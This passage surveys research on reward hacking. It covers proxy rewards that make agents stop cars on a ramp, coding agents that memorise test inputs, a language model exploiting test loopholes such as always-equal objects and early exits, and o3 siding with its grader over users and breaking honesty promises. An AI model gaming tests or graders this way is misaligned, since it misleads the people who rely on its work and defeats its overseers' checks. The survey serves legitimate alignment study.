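In most of the cases so far, designers changed a measure because something had gone wrong, and they often changed other things at the same time. An experimenter can instead keep the intended task fixed, write several measures for it and compare the resulting agents. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) did this with nine altered rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. For each one, they also wrote a "true" reward to represent the intended task, then trained agents on the altered reward and scored them on both.

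### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

The agents worked in four simulated settings. In the first, they controlled a few self-driving cars among human drivers. In the second, they tightened or relaxed social distancing rules in a population modelled on Austin, Texas. In the third, they gave insulin to a patient with type 1 diabetes, and in the fourth, they flew a plane in the Atari game Riverraid.

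Pan and colleagues altered the rewards in three ways:

- Wrong weights: the reward covers the right things but gives one of them too little importance, such as the penalty for changing lanes.
- Wrong concept: the reward uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as the average speed of traffic in place of the average commuting time.
- Wrong scope: the reward covers too small an area or too short a time, such as traffic speed near one junction.

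The table shows whether larger neural networks did worse on the true reward and, if so, whether the drop was sudden.

| Setting | Error | Altered reward | True reward fell | Sudden drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weights | Too small a penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Weights | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Concept | Speed in place of commuting time | Yes | Yes |
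| Traffic | Scope | Speed near the junction only | Yes | Yes |
| COVID | Weights | Too little weight on health | No | No |
| COVID | Concept | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Weights | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Concept | Penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Concept | Health risk in place of cost | Yes | No |

Wrong weights caused harm in one of four cases, and wrong concepts in three of four. Pan and colleagues chose how wrong each reward was, and a more extreme weight could have caused more harm, so these results don't show that wrong weights are safer.

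Pan and colleagues also chose the true rewards, and the insulin results depend heavily on that choice. The agents learned to minimise health risk, but the true reward was the expected cost to a patient with little money. At the assumed prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, a treatment plan would have to prevent one visit for about every 4,200 extra units to break even. The larger networks' plans made dangerously low blood sugar less likely but used so much insulin that they cost more overall. A patient who cared mainly about safety would consider the same plans an improvement.

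### More capable agents and sudden drops

Pan and colleagues varied network size by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting. Larger networks generally scored higher on the altered reward, but in five of the nine cases they scored lower on the true one.

The clearest example is a junction where a side road joins a highway. The intended task was to keep commuting times short, but the altered reward measured average speed. Smaller networks let the self-driving cars merge, which slowed the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the self-driving cars on the side road so that the highway traffic never slowed down.

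Some invented numbers show why stopping can score better than merging on average speed. Suppose there are 19 cars on the highway and one on the side road. If the car merges, all 20 travel at 22 metres per second. If it stops, the others travel at 25, and the average speed rises to 23.75 even though one car isn't moving. Over one kilometre, the average journey time is about 45 seconds with merging, but 68 seconds with stopping if the stopped car eventually takes ten minutes.

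The change from merging to stopping was abrupt. Pan and colleagues call such a change a phase transition, where the agent behaves differently above some level of capability and the true reward drops sharply. They saw this in four of the five harmful cases. For example, under the COVID reward that left out political cost, larger networks imposed strict rules much earlier, before hospitals showed clear signs of an outbreak. This kept both hospital use and average restrictions low, but it would be hard to defend to the public.

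Pan and colleagues also tested kinds of capability other than network size. Giving the agent finer control over a car's acceleration left the altered reward about the same but reduced the true one. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, also slightly reduced the true reward. In Riverraid, where the altered reward put too little weight on smooth movement, larger networks did not reduce the true reward, but longer training eventually did. Both rewards rose at first, and then the true one fell.

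A "no" in the table does not rule out exploits. Under the other Riverraid reward, which penalised shooting, larger networks flew better, survived longer and scored more points in the game, as intended. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game kept running, so they survived without flying.

Checking whether a proxy rises and falls with the true reward can fail to reveal a bad proxy. Pan and colleagues calculated this correlation for agents early in training and for fully trained ones. It was positive in most cases, often strongly, including cases in which the true reward later fell. The correlation describes only behaviour the agents have already shown, and further training can lead them to behaviour for which the two rewards no longer rise and fall together.

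Pan and colleagues also tested automatic detectors that compared each agent's actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. One detector gave a problematic agent a higher warning score than an acceptable one 89 percent of the time on a traffic task, but only 45 percent of the time on the COVID task, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. Every detector did poorly on at least one task.

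### Coding tasks where stronger models game less

Later work on software has found the opposite relationship with capability. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 large projects, from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests for individual features, while hidden tests checked that those features worked together, as the specification required. For a database, the visible tests might check joining, grouping and filtering separately, and a hidden test would use all three in one query.

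Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between the visible and hidden scores was smaller for stronger language models, but never zero. It also grew with the size of the project. Among the runs with the largest gaps, a tenfold increase in the length of the reference program was associated with a gap about 27 percentage points wider. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs in a table.

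The two studies' results probably differ because of what a perfect score requires. At Pan's junction, the best way to raise average speed was to stop the merging cars, so a better optimiser did more harm. A database that fully meets its specification passes both sets of tests, so a stronger model can score perfectly by doing the task properly. The comparison is also imperfect because a gap between scores on the two sets of tests can come from bugs rather than gaming. Weaker models write more bugs, which may explain some of their larger gaps.

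More capability is therefore likely to help when the intended solution gets the top score and the agent can find it, and to hurt when an unintended solution scores higher.

### Rewards tuned by trial and error

Pan and colleagues wrote faulty rewards deliberately, while Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how experts write them unintentionally. In their survey of reinforcement learning experts, 92 percent reported designing rewards by trial and error, which means writing a reward, training an agent, looking at what it does and adjusting the reward.

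Adjusting a reward through trials with one learning algorithm tunes the reward to that algorithm. In computer experiments and a study of experts at work, Booth and colleagues found that a reward that suited one algorithm, or one choice of settings, could do poorly with another. Upgrading the algorithm can therefore make a working reward a bad one, even if the designer leaves the reward unchanged.

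The experts also tended to rate each situation by how good it seemed, although an agent maximises the total of those ratings over time. Booth and colleagues used a small simulated world in which an agent has to find food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The agent's task is to spend as little time hungry as possible.

Suppose an expert gives an agent 1 point per step when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is only hungry, and nothing when it is thirsty. An agent that stays beside the water and never eats earns 0.5 on every step. An agent that travels between food and water averages 0.45 if it is satisfied 30 percent of the time, only hungry another 30 percent, and thirsty the rest. (These numbers are invented.) The agent that never eats scores higher, even though the order of the rewards looks sensible. Reducing the reward for being only hungry to 0.1 would reverse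 the result, with the agent at the water averaging 0.1 and the traveller 0.33.

### Changing the reward during training

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, changed the reward partway through training and tracked the exploits. They trained a 14-billion-parameter language model to solve programming problems. Its reward was the share of tests it passed, and the test program had three known loopholes. A solution could return an object that compares as equal to anything, end the program before a test could fail, or add a settings file that interferes with the tests. They used a complete set of tests, which the model did not train on at first, to check whether its solutions worked.

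After 164 training steps, the model was regularly using the loopholes. At about step 180, when roughly 40 percent of its solutions were exploits, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and continued training each copy under a different reward. They did not tell the model about any change.

Three of the copies had two loopholes closed and one left open. Sixty steps later, between 49 and 61 percent of their solutions used the remaining loophole, so closing the other two had mostly shifted the gaming instead of stopping it.

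Beigi and colleagues trained another copy of the model on the complete tests. Its rate of gaming fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and later to 3 percent, so the redefinition appeared to work. After 80 steps, they restored the original faulty tests. The model then took 22 steps to start gaming regularly again, compared with 164 the first time.

Part of that difference is to be expected, because the first 164 steps included the time it took to discover the loopholes, while the retrained model was still using them in 3 percent of its solutions. Restoring the old reward only had to make an existing behaviour common again, much as selection for distance did with rolling robots that were already in the population.

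The model also seemed to keep its understanding of the loopholes. Beigi and colleagues showed it faulty solutions that the tests would accept, and asked whether each was correct, whether it would pass, and why. The share of solutions for which the model answered all three questions correctly stayed at about 73 percent while it trained on the complete tests, but fell to about 15 percent in a copy that received random rewards.

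These experiments used one model and three loopholes the researchers already knew about. They show that a better measure can suppress an exploit without removing the ability to use it. A longer period under the complete tests might have removed more of that ability.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Beigi's model reasoned about its tests in words. Late in training, for example, it wrote that an answer did not solve the problem but that "the tests will still accept it". A model that reasons this way might respond to a new measure before receiving any reward under it.

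In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested models for reward-seeking by changing what the models believed about their grader, the automatic process that scores their answers. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

Ordinary tests cannot easily detect this. If the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader and a model that follows the developers do the same thing. The researchers therefore made the two disagree:

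1. They took two copies of a model and wrote thousands of invented documents for each, such as memos, news articles and research papers.
2. One copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards one style of code and users prefer another. For the second copy, the preferences were reversed.
3. Both copies then did the same coding tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used a given style.

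The styles were harmless alternatives, such as single or double quotation marks. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style A, the result is

gap = R(grader prefers A, users prefer B) − R(grader prefers B, users prefer A).

A model that always follows the grader has a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always follows users has a gap of −100, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

The documents described only what people and graders preferred and never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might have copied the behaviour. Højmark and colleagues also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, since a model may recognise such a prompt as a test. In one of their examples, a model treated a stated grader preference as a trap and chose the other side.

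An earlier version of the method failed because it described only one party's preference. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The later version describes two parties who openly disagree, so the model can't satisfy both. Højmark and colleagues tested it on three models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership, and on short coding tasks it identified the right party each time.

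They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, before any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against users, developers or the law. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other.

One experiment concerned honesty instead of style. The model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model did this.

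| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion did not make it less honest. Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed its behavior much more. It then kept the promise, even though the documents said its developers wanted the task completed.

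Højmark and colleagues also compared an ordinary version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, with one trained to cheat on tests. The average gap in favour of the grader was 33 points for the ordinary version and 86 for the one trained to cheat. This suggests that learning to exploit particular measures can make a model more sensitive in general to what graders reward.

### Agents that do and do not represent their grader

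Krčah's creatures had no information about how the computer scored a jump, so a new measure could affect only which of them had offspring. The late version of o3 changed its behaviour without receiving any reward from the grader described in the documents. Training it to predict the text changed its weights, but rewarded neither honesty nor completing the task. The model already tended to do what it believed the grader would reward, and the documents changed its belief about what that was. A model like this may follow a redefinition as soon as it learns of one.

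A designer who corrects a measure and describes the correction might therefore get the intended behaviour without much retraining. But the model follows its belief about the measure, which may be wrong, and it may look for clues about the grader where the designer did not mean to leave any. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, a user asked for an odd number, while other text in the prompt showed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should ignore the user and satisfy the grader. They chose this example because it is striking, so it does not show how common such reasoning is. On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, the two o3 versions reasoned explicitly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of attempts.

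Testing a repair also becomes harder when a model can form beliefs about its grader. When Krčah watched a creature tip over, he learned what it would do in any similar trial. But a model that behaves well under a corrected measure may be doing the intended task for its own sake or because it believes the grader checks for it. In the second case, it may behave differently when no grader is present or when it thinks the grader can't see a mistake.

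The distinction between the two kinds of agent is blurry. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a matter of degree that can vary between types of task. A model might reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Training can raise a model's score without making it think about graders, because the model can instead learn a separate habit for each task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning, which splits the change in a trait into the training pressures that cause it. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total compute, favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

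If a model's 10,000 training attempts are split evenly across ten environments, it has 1,000 attempts to learn the habits that suit each one, but with 1,000 environments it has only ten. A strategy that works in every environment, such as finding out what the grader checks, still benefits from all 10,000 attempts.

An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, explores a toy model of the same process. Each attempt either includes reasoning about reward or does not, and the model can get better at the task in both ways. If p is the probability of reasoning about reward, a simplified version is

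growth in the log-odds of p ∝ p(1 − p) × (s_reward − s_direct) × [1 + c(N − 1)].

Here s_reward and s_direct are the average scores with and without reward-seeking reasoning, N is the number of environments, and c is the fraction of what the model learns in one environment that carries over to another. The factor p(1 − p) makes this reasoning grow slowly while it is rare, because training can reinforce it only when it occurs. Meanwhile, direct skills improve and the difference between the two scores shrinks, so reward-seeking has to become common before its advantage disappears.

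More environments speed up its growth. If c is 0.1, the last factor is 10 with 91 environments and 100 with 991. In this version, reasoning that starts ten times rarer can still take over if there are about eleven times as many environments. In the full toy model, enough variety also makes up for a low starting probability.

The result requires that reasoning about reward give an advantage at the start and transfer between environments at least as well as direct skills do. The model also assumes that getting better at a task directly does not help an agent that reasons about reward. Readers of the post objected that other abilities, such as arithmetic, also transfer widely without being reward-seeking, and that the model leaves out the disadvantage of the extra reasoning. If varied training mainly rewards general competence, it could improve problem-solving without increasing reward-seeking.

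The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it. Højmark and colleagues compared stages of a single training run, which differed in the amount of training, not in how diverse it was. A direct test would train copies of one model on different numbers of environments, keeping the total number of attempts the same, and then measure the gap for each copy.

### Other explanations for the o3 results

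In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or training too different from o3's, or it may have absorbed the documents less well. The result is still evidence against assuming that all such training produces reward-seeking.

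The rise in o3 could also reflect better knowledge of graders. Longer training may make it easier for a model to connect documents about graders with a coding task and recall them when they are relevant. Højmark and colleagues report that, in some settings, their models often failed to recall the invented facts. The small changes in the comparisons without a grader are evidence against a general improvement in using the documents, but not against one specific to graders.

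A model might also take the grader as the best evidence of what its developers want. The documents describe what OpenAI's leadership prefers, but OpenAI also built the grader, and a reader could reasonably trust the company's actions over its memos. This explanation is weaker when the grader conflicts with what users want. It also makes little practical difference when the grader is faulty, because the model would still do what the grader rewards.

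Even if the later versions do care more about the grader, their motive is unclear. A model may want approval for its own sake, or to avoid being changed and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues do not try to separate these motives, since both produce the same behaviour while a grader is present. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking as one of several motives that training could favour because they apply in every context. It argues that a model with a hidden long-term goal must also reason that it should seek approval only while this serves the goal. If the model never uses that reasoning during training, the reasoning may fade and leave a model that simply seeks approval. To tell the two motives apart, a researcher would have to guess the hidden goal and then test the model in a situation where that goal conflicts with approval.

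## When one objective can safely replace another

Designers usually find out whether a new measure works by training another agent on it, but sometimes they can prove it in advance. A proof from 1999 shows that adding one kind of bonus never changes which behaviour is best. A proof from 2022 shows that most other replacements rank at least two behaviours in the wrong order, though a measure can do that and still rank the best behaviour first.

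### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng and colleagues studied bonuses that a designer adds to an existing reward to help an agent learn. Let s be the agent's current state, a its action and s′ the next state. R is the original reward for the step. The designer also gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. The bonus for the step is

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The theorem is that the best policies under R + F are exactly the best policies under R.

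To see why, add up the bonuses over a trial that passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_N. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, writes out this sum:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_{N−1})] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two terms cancel. The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because the trial starts in s₀.

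The obvious repair for Randløv and Alstrøm's circling bicycle has this form, with Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal and γ equal to 1. A cyclist who rides from 100 metres to 90 metres from the goal earns −90 − (−100) = 10 points and loses them on the way back. The original bonus, which rewarded progress toward the goal but did not penalise moving away, would have given 10 points per loop.

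If γ is less than 1, a single loop can earn a small positive bonus, because the penalty for riding back comes later and counts for less. Circling still gives no advantage over other routes, because on an endless ride γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero and the bonuses add up to 100 for every route that starts 100 metres away.

Ng and colleagues' own proof looks at one decision at a time. Let Q(s, a) be the most reward the agent can expect in total if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

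Q(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

where E is the average over possible next states and the maximum is over the next action a′. Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides, and adding and subtracting γΦ(s′) on the right, gives

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

This is the Bellman equation for the reward R + F, with Q − Φ in place of Q. The bonus therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s). If pedalling was worth 9 and braking 7 in a state with potential 4, they are now worth 5 and 3, and pedalling is still better. The bonus lowers the values under any policy by the same Φ(s), so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

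Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying it by a positive number, can make a worse policy look best in some environment. A designer who knows the environment well may still find another bonus that is safe there.

When trials end, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) can change which behaviour scores best, because it depends on where the agent finishes. In Grześ's example, an agent can finish in a state with no reward and a potential of 1,000, or in one with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a potential of zero with γ = 1, it gets 1,000 for the unrewarded ending and 110 for the rewarded one. The solution is to set the potential to zero wherever a trial stops, including when time runs out. The cyclist's final step then adds a bonus equal to the remaining distance, so every ride from 100 metres gets the same total bonus.

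### A harmless bonus on a faulty reward

The theorem protects the original reward, whatever it is. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026), for example, a simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It is supposed to carry the dirt to a bin, but it can also cover the dirt with a rug. The reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, up to a maximum of 24.

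Osei added a potential-based bonus for approaching dirt and, once the robot was carrying some, for approaching the bin. Without it, the robot would have found too few rewards to learn either method in the time available. After 500 practice episodes, the trained robot scored 23 but had delivered nothing. The bonus had helped it maximise the sensor's count, as intended.

### Two rewards that disagree about two policies

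The next result concerns replacing the reward altogether. Let J₁(π) be the total that a policy π can expect under one reward, and J₂(π) its total under another. Skalse and colleagues call the two rewards hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from one policy to the other raises the total under the first reward and lowers it under the second. A pair of policies that ties under either reward does not count.

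One example is a robot that cleans a house, where the true reward is one point for each clean room. The table compares this reward with two simpler proxies, one that counts only the attic and one that counts the attic and the bedroom.

| Policy | True reward | Attic only | Attic and bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean all three rooms | 3 | 1 | 2 |

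The attic-only proxy is hackable because it ranks the first policy above the second, while the true reward ranks the second above the first. The other proxy ranks them equally and remains unhackable even if we include all eight combinations of rooms the robot could clean.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The second proxy is safe only if the robot makes no random choices. Suppose one robot always cleans only the attic, which earns 1 point under both rewards. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 percent of the time, so its true reward is 1.9 but its proxy reward is only 0.9. Random choices let a policy give up a little proxy reward for a lot of true reward, so leaving a room out of the proxy can now reverse the ranking of two policies instead of only tying them.

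Skalse and colleagues proved that when all stochastic policies are allowed in an environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The argument is simplest for an agent that can toss a weighted coin at the start of a trial and follow one of two policies throughout:

1. Suppose two rewards are unhackable and neither is constant. Then some policy is best under both, and some policy is worst under both.
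2. Mix these two. The mixture π_λ follows the best policy with probability λ and the worst with probability 1 − λ, so its value rises steadily with λ under both rewards.
3. Take any other policy π. Under the first reward it is worth as much as some mixture, say the one with λ = 0.4. Suppose that under the second reward it is worth as much as the mixture with λ = 0.6.
4. The mixture with λ = 0.5 is then better than π under the first reward and worse under the second, which contradicts step 1.

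The two values of λ must therefore be equal for every policy, and so the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

An agent that chooses afresh in each state, with no memory of an earlier coin toss, needs a different proof. It relies on the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum,

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F^π(s, a),

where F^π(s, a) is the expected number of times that π takes action a in state s, with later visits counting for less. (This F has nothing to do with the bonus above.) If the visit counts can vary a little in every possible direction, two different weighted sums will almost always have a direction in which one rises and the other falls. The only exceptions are the two in the theorem.

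This result requires only a small region of policies, so some obvious restrictions do not help. Skalse and colleagues show that it still holds if a designer considers only policies that are nearly optimal, or only those that rarely act at random.

### The exception for finite sets

If the agent can choose from only finitely many policies, a useful unhackable proxy always exists. For the cleaning robot, we can find one by starting with the true reward and gradually lowering the points for the kitchen from 1 to 0. Without random policies, this never reverses the ranking of two choices of rooms. A reversal would require a negative reward for the kitchen, so that cleaning it lowered the score. Skalse and colleagues' general proof also changes the reward gradually, moving towards one that reverses the ranking of two policies and stopping where they are tied.

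*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds to this theorem the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. They do lie on one line if, for example, a robot can only choose how to divide its time between two rooms. As the robot spends more time in one room, any reward rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same, so two rewards that are not constant must rank the policies in either the same order or the opposite order.

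The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists, but the designer's proxy may not be safe. Any run of an evolutionary algorithm also tests finitely many candidates, but the designer doesn't know in advance which ones, so this is little help in choosing a measure.

The same paper extends the definition to simulators. Two simulators are exploitable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders under the same reward. This is again almost unavoidable on large sets of policies. But for finite sets, there is no matching guarantee that a useful safe simulator exists, because changes in the physics affect a policy's value in more complicated ways than changes in the reward do. The paper does find a safe time limit for planning in an imperfect simulator, within which only small reversals are possible.

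### Staying close to a policy that already works

A proxy can be useful without ranking every policy correctly. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a reference policy, such as ordinary human driving, and require only that the proxy and the true reward be correlated across the situations and actions that this policy produces. They define reward hacking as what happens when training on the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy.

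Their main theorem limits how badly training can go wrong. Let r be the correlation, and measure gains over the reference policy in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

The last symbol measures how far the new policy has moved from the reference policy:

χ² = Σ μ(s, a)² / μ_ref(s, a) − 1.

Here μ(s, a) is the share of its time that the new policy spends taking action a in state s, and μ_ref(s, a) is the same share for the reference policy. χ² is zero if the two shares are equal for every state and action.

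Suppose r is 0.8. If the reference policy spends half its time in one group of situations, the new policy spends 60 percent of its time there, and the mix within each group stays the same, χ² is 0.04. The square root is then 0.12, so a proxy gain of 0.15 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.0375. Now suppose the new policy spends half its time doing something the reference policy does once in 10,000 steps, such as stopping on a highway ramp. Then χ² is about 2,500, and the proxy gain guarantees a true gain only if it exceeds 30 standard deviations.

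Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained agents to maximise the proxy minus a penalty based on χ². Three of their five test settings came from Pan and colleagues' experiments, although they reversed the insulin objectives, making health the true objective and cost the proxy. The fourth was a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes and can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The fifth was a language model trained on a learned reward. The table shows true rewards for the first four settings, and higher is better.

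| Setting | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with χ² penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| COVID | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone produced policies much worse than the reference policy in every setting, while adding the penalty produced policies better than the reference. In the COVID setting the gain was small compared with what training on the true reward achieved, perhaps because the best policies there are very different from the reference policy. The figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer without access to that reward could not do. They found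 that the χ² penalty worked reasonably well over a wide range of strengths.

The penalty needs to cover where the agent ends up as well as what it does. An insulin controller that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes similar actions, but over time the patient's blood sugar can drift far outside the healthy range. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised only differences in actions, their controllers did no better than the reference policy.

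### Does every repair have to fail?

Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that almost any repaired reward is still hackable. It does not follow that an exploit must remain, or that the next agent will find one. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

One reason is that a reward can rank some policies wrongly and still put the right one first. Osei's repair of the cleaning reward is an example. The robot now lost two points each time it covered dirt, and two more if it was still carrying dirt when time ran out. In this small world, dirt can disappear from the sensor's view in only three ways: the robot delivers it, covers it or picks it up without delivering it. If "cost" is the number of times that the second or third happens, then

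increase in sensor count = deliveries + cost.

Leaving aside the bonus and any discounting, the repaired reward is therefore

increase in sensor count − 2 × cost = deliveries − cost.

This reward is still hackable. A robot that delivers one patch of dirt and covers two scores −1, less than a robot that does nothing, although it has done more of the intended task. But the highest possible score is 4, and the only way to get it is to deliver all four patches. No further repair is needed to make the intended behaviour the best one. (A penalty of one point instead of two would have reproduced the intended reward exactly.)

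The robot that Osei trained on the repaired reward covered no dirt and delivered two patches. It had also learned partly from demonstrations of proper cleaning, so the new reward does not fully explain this behavior. The repair was complete because Osei could list every way for dirt to disappear, which is rarely possible outside a toy world.

Even when an exploit has the highest score, the search may not find it. If one in a million random candidates contains an exploit, a search that tests 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of finding one, while a search that tests 10 million will almost certainly find one. Evolution and reinforcement learning do not sample at random, so their odds depend on whether small improvements lead towards the exploit, a factor the theorem does not cover.

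Whether a proxy can safely replace the true objective also depends on the size of its errors. A candidate's proxy score is its true value plus an error. If true values and errors both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero and the same spread, a candidate with a proxy score of 10 has a true value of 5 on average, and selecting more strongly for high scores keeps helping. If very large errors are much more common than very large true values, the top candidates owe their scores mostly to error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how stronger selection then becomes useless, or even harmful if the errors are extreme enough. A repair that removes the largest errors can therefore be worthwhile even if it leaves many small ones.

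### Arguments that gaming is inevitable

Wang and Huang (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, they call reward hacking "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They treat quality as N separate aspects, of which the evaluator measures only K. An agent with limited effort then puts less into the unmeasured aspects than the designer would like, and the overall result is worse than it could have been.

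Suppose, for example, that a task has three equally important aspects and that the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The agent has 99 units of effort and gives equal weight to the designer's goals and the evaluator's score.

| Aspects measured | Effort on each aspect | Total quality | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66, 16.5, 16.5 | 16.25 | 5.7% |
| Two | 44, 44, 11 | 16.58 | 3.8% |
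| All three | 33, 33, 33 | 17.23 | None |

With one or two aspects measured, the result falls short of the best possible, as the proof requires, but each repair reduces the shortfall and the last one removes it. Wang and Huang assume, but do not prove, that K is smaller than N. They accept that in formal verification an evaluator may cover everything, but consider this unrealistic for general AI. Their model also covers only a single period, so it does not describe a sequence of repairs.

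Another argument is that each tool an agent gains can interact with all its earlier ones, so the number of possible failures grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If every tool and every pair of tools needs a check, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. A team that adds five checks per tool would cover 91 percent of them with 10 tools and 10 percent with 100.

In Wang and Huang's model, the designer's objective is a single number, the weighted sum of all the aspects. An evaluator that reported this number would cause no distortion, but calculating it correctly is difficult. Their response to the objection that one test of the final result can cover many interactions at once is therefore not convincing. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one dimension of feedback and leaves the rest uncontrolled.

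Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) is about extremely capable agents. They agree that most known cases of reward hacking are harmless and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that if a fixed objective depends only on outcomes, making it safe for a sufficiently capable agent would take an impractical amount of information about what people want. Their model assumes that the agent understands its environment and finds the policy with the highest proxy reward. This supplies the step missing from the argument based on Skalse and colleagues' theorem, but only for agents that can find that policy. Marklund and colleagues also show that, under their conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results.

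### Proofs and experiments on repeated repair

Repeated repair can also come with guarantees. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, propose the following cycle:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Compare examples of its behaviour with examples from a reference policy, and record which a person prefers.
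3. Add a correction to the reward so that it agrees with all the preferences recorded so far.
4. Train again on the corrected reward.

If a round of repair leaves the trained policy unchanged, that policy is provably at least as good as the reference policy. Roughly, if the reference policy were better, the recorded preferences would have forced a correction, and training would have produced a different policy. The proof needs strong assumptions, including error-free preferences and training that always finds the best policy. It also does not show that the policy will ever stop changing, and the guarantee is weak if the reference policy is poor.

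For a variant that explores more widely, the total shortfall from the best policy provably grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Quadrupling the rounds therefore at most about doubles the total, which halves the average per round. Under these assumptions (among them that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features), enough rounds of repair bring the average shortfall as close to zero as the designer likes.

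Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the simpler cycle in their experiments, with a computer in place of the person. The final policies beat the reference policy in all four settings. When the team then trained on the repaired rewards for longer than it had during the repairs, the results stayed the same or improved in the traffic and COVID settings but eventually got worse in the insulin setting. A repaired reward may therefore fail under longer training.

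Experiments with language models show that a repair can improve the measure even when it leaves exploits open. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a system that repairs rubrics, the lists of criteria a model uses to grade answers. An attacking model looks for bad answers that score well, and the system adds criteria against them. After the first repair, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases, or 84 percent. Yet the share of tasks on which the honest answer scored highest rose from 0.1 to 33 percent over the whole process. Training with repeated repairs also raised accuracy from 50.6 to 53.3 percent.

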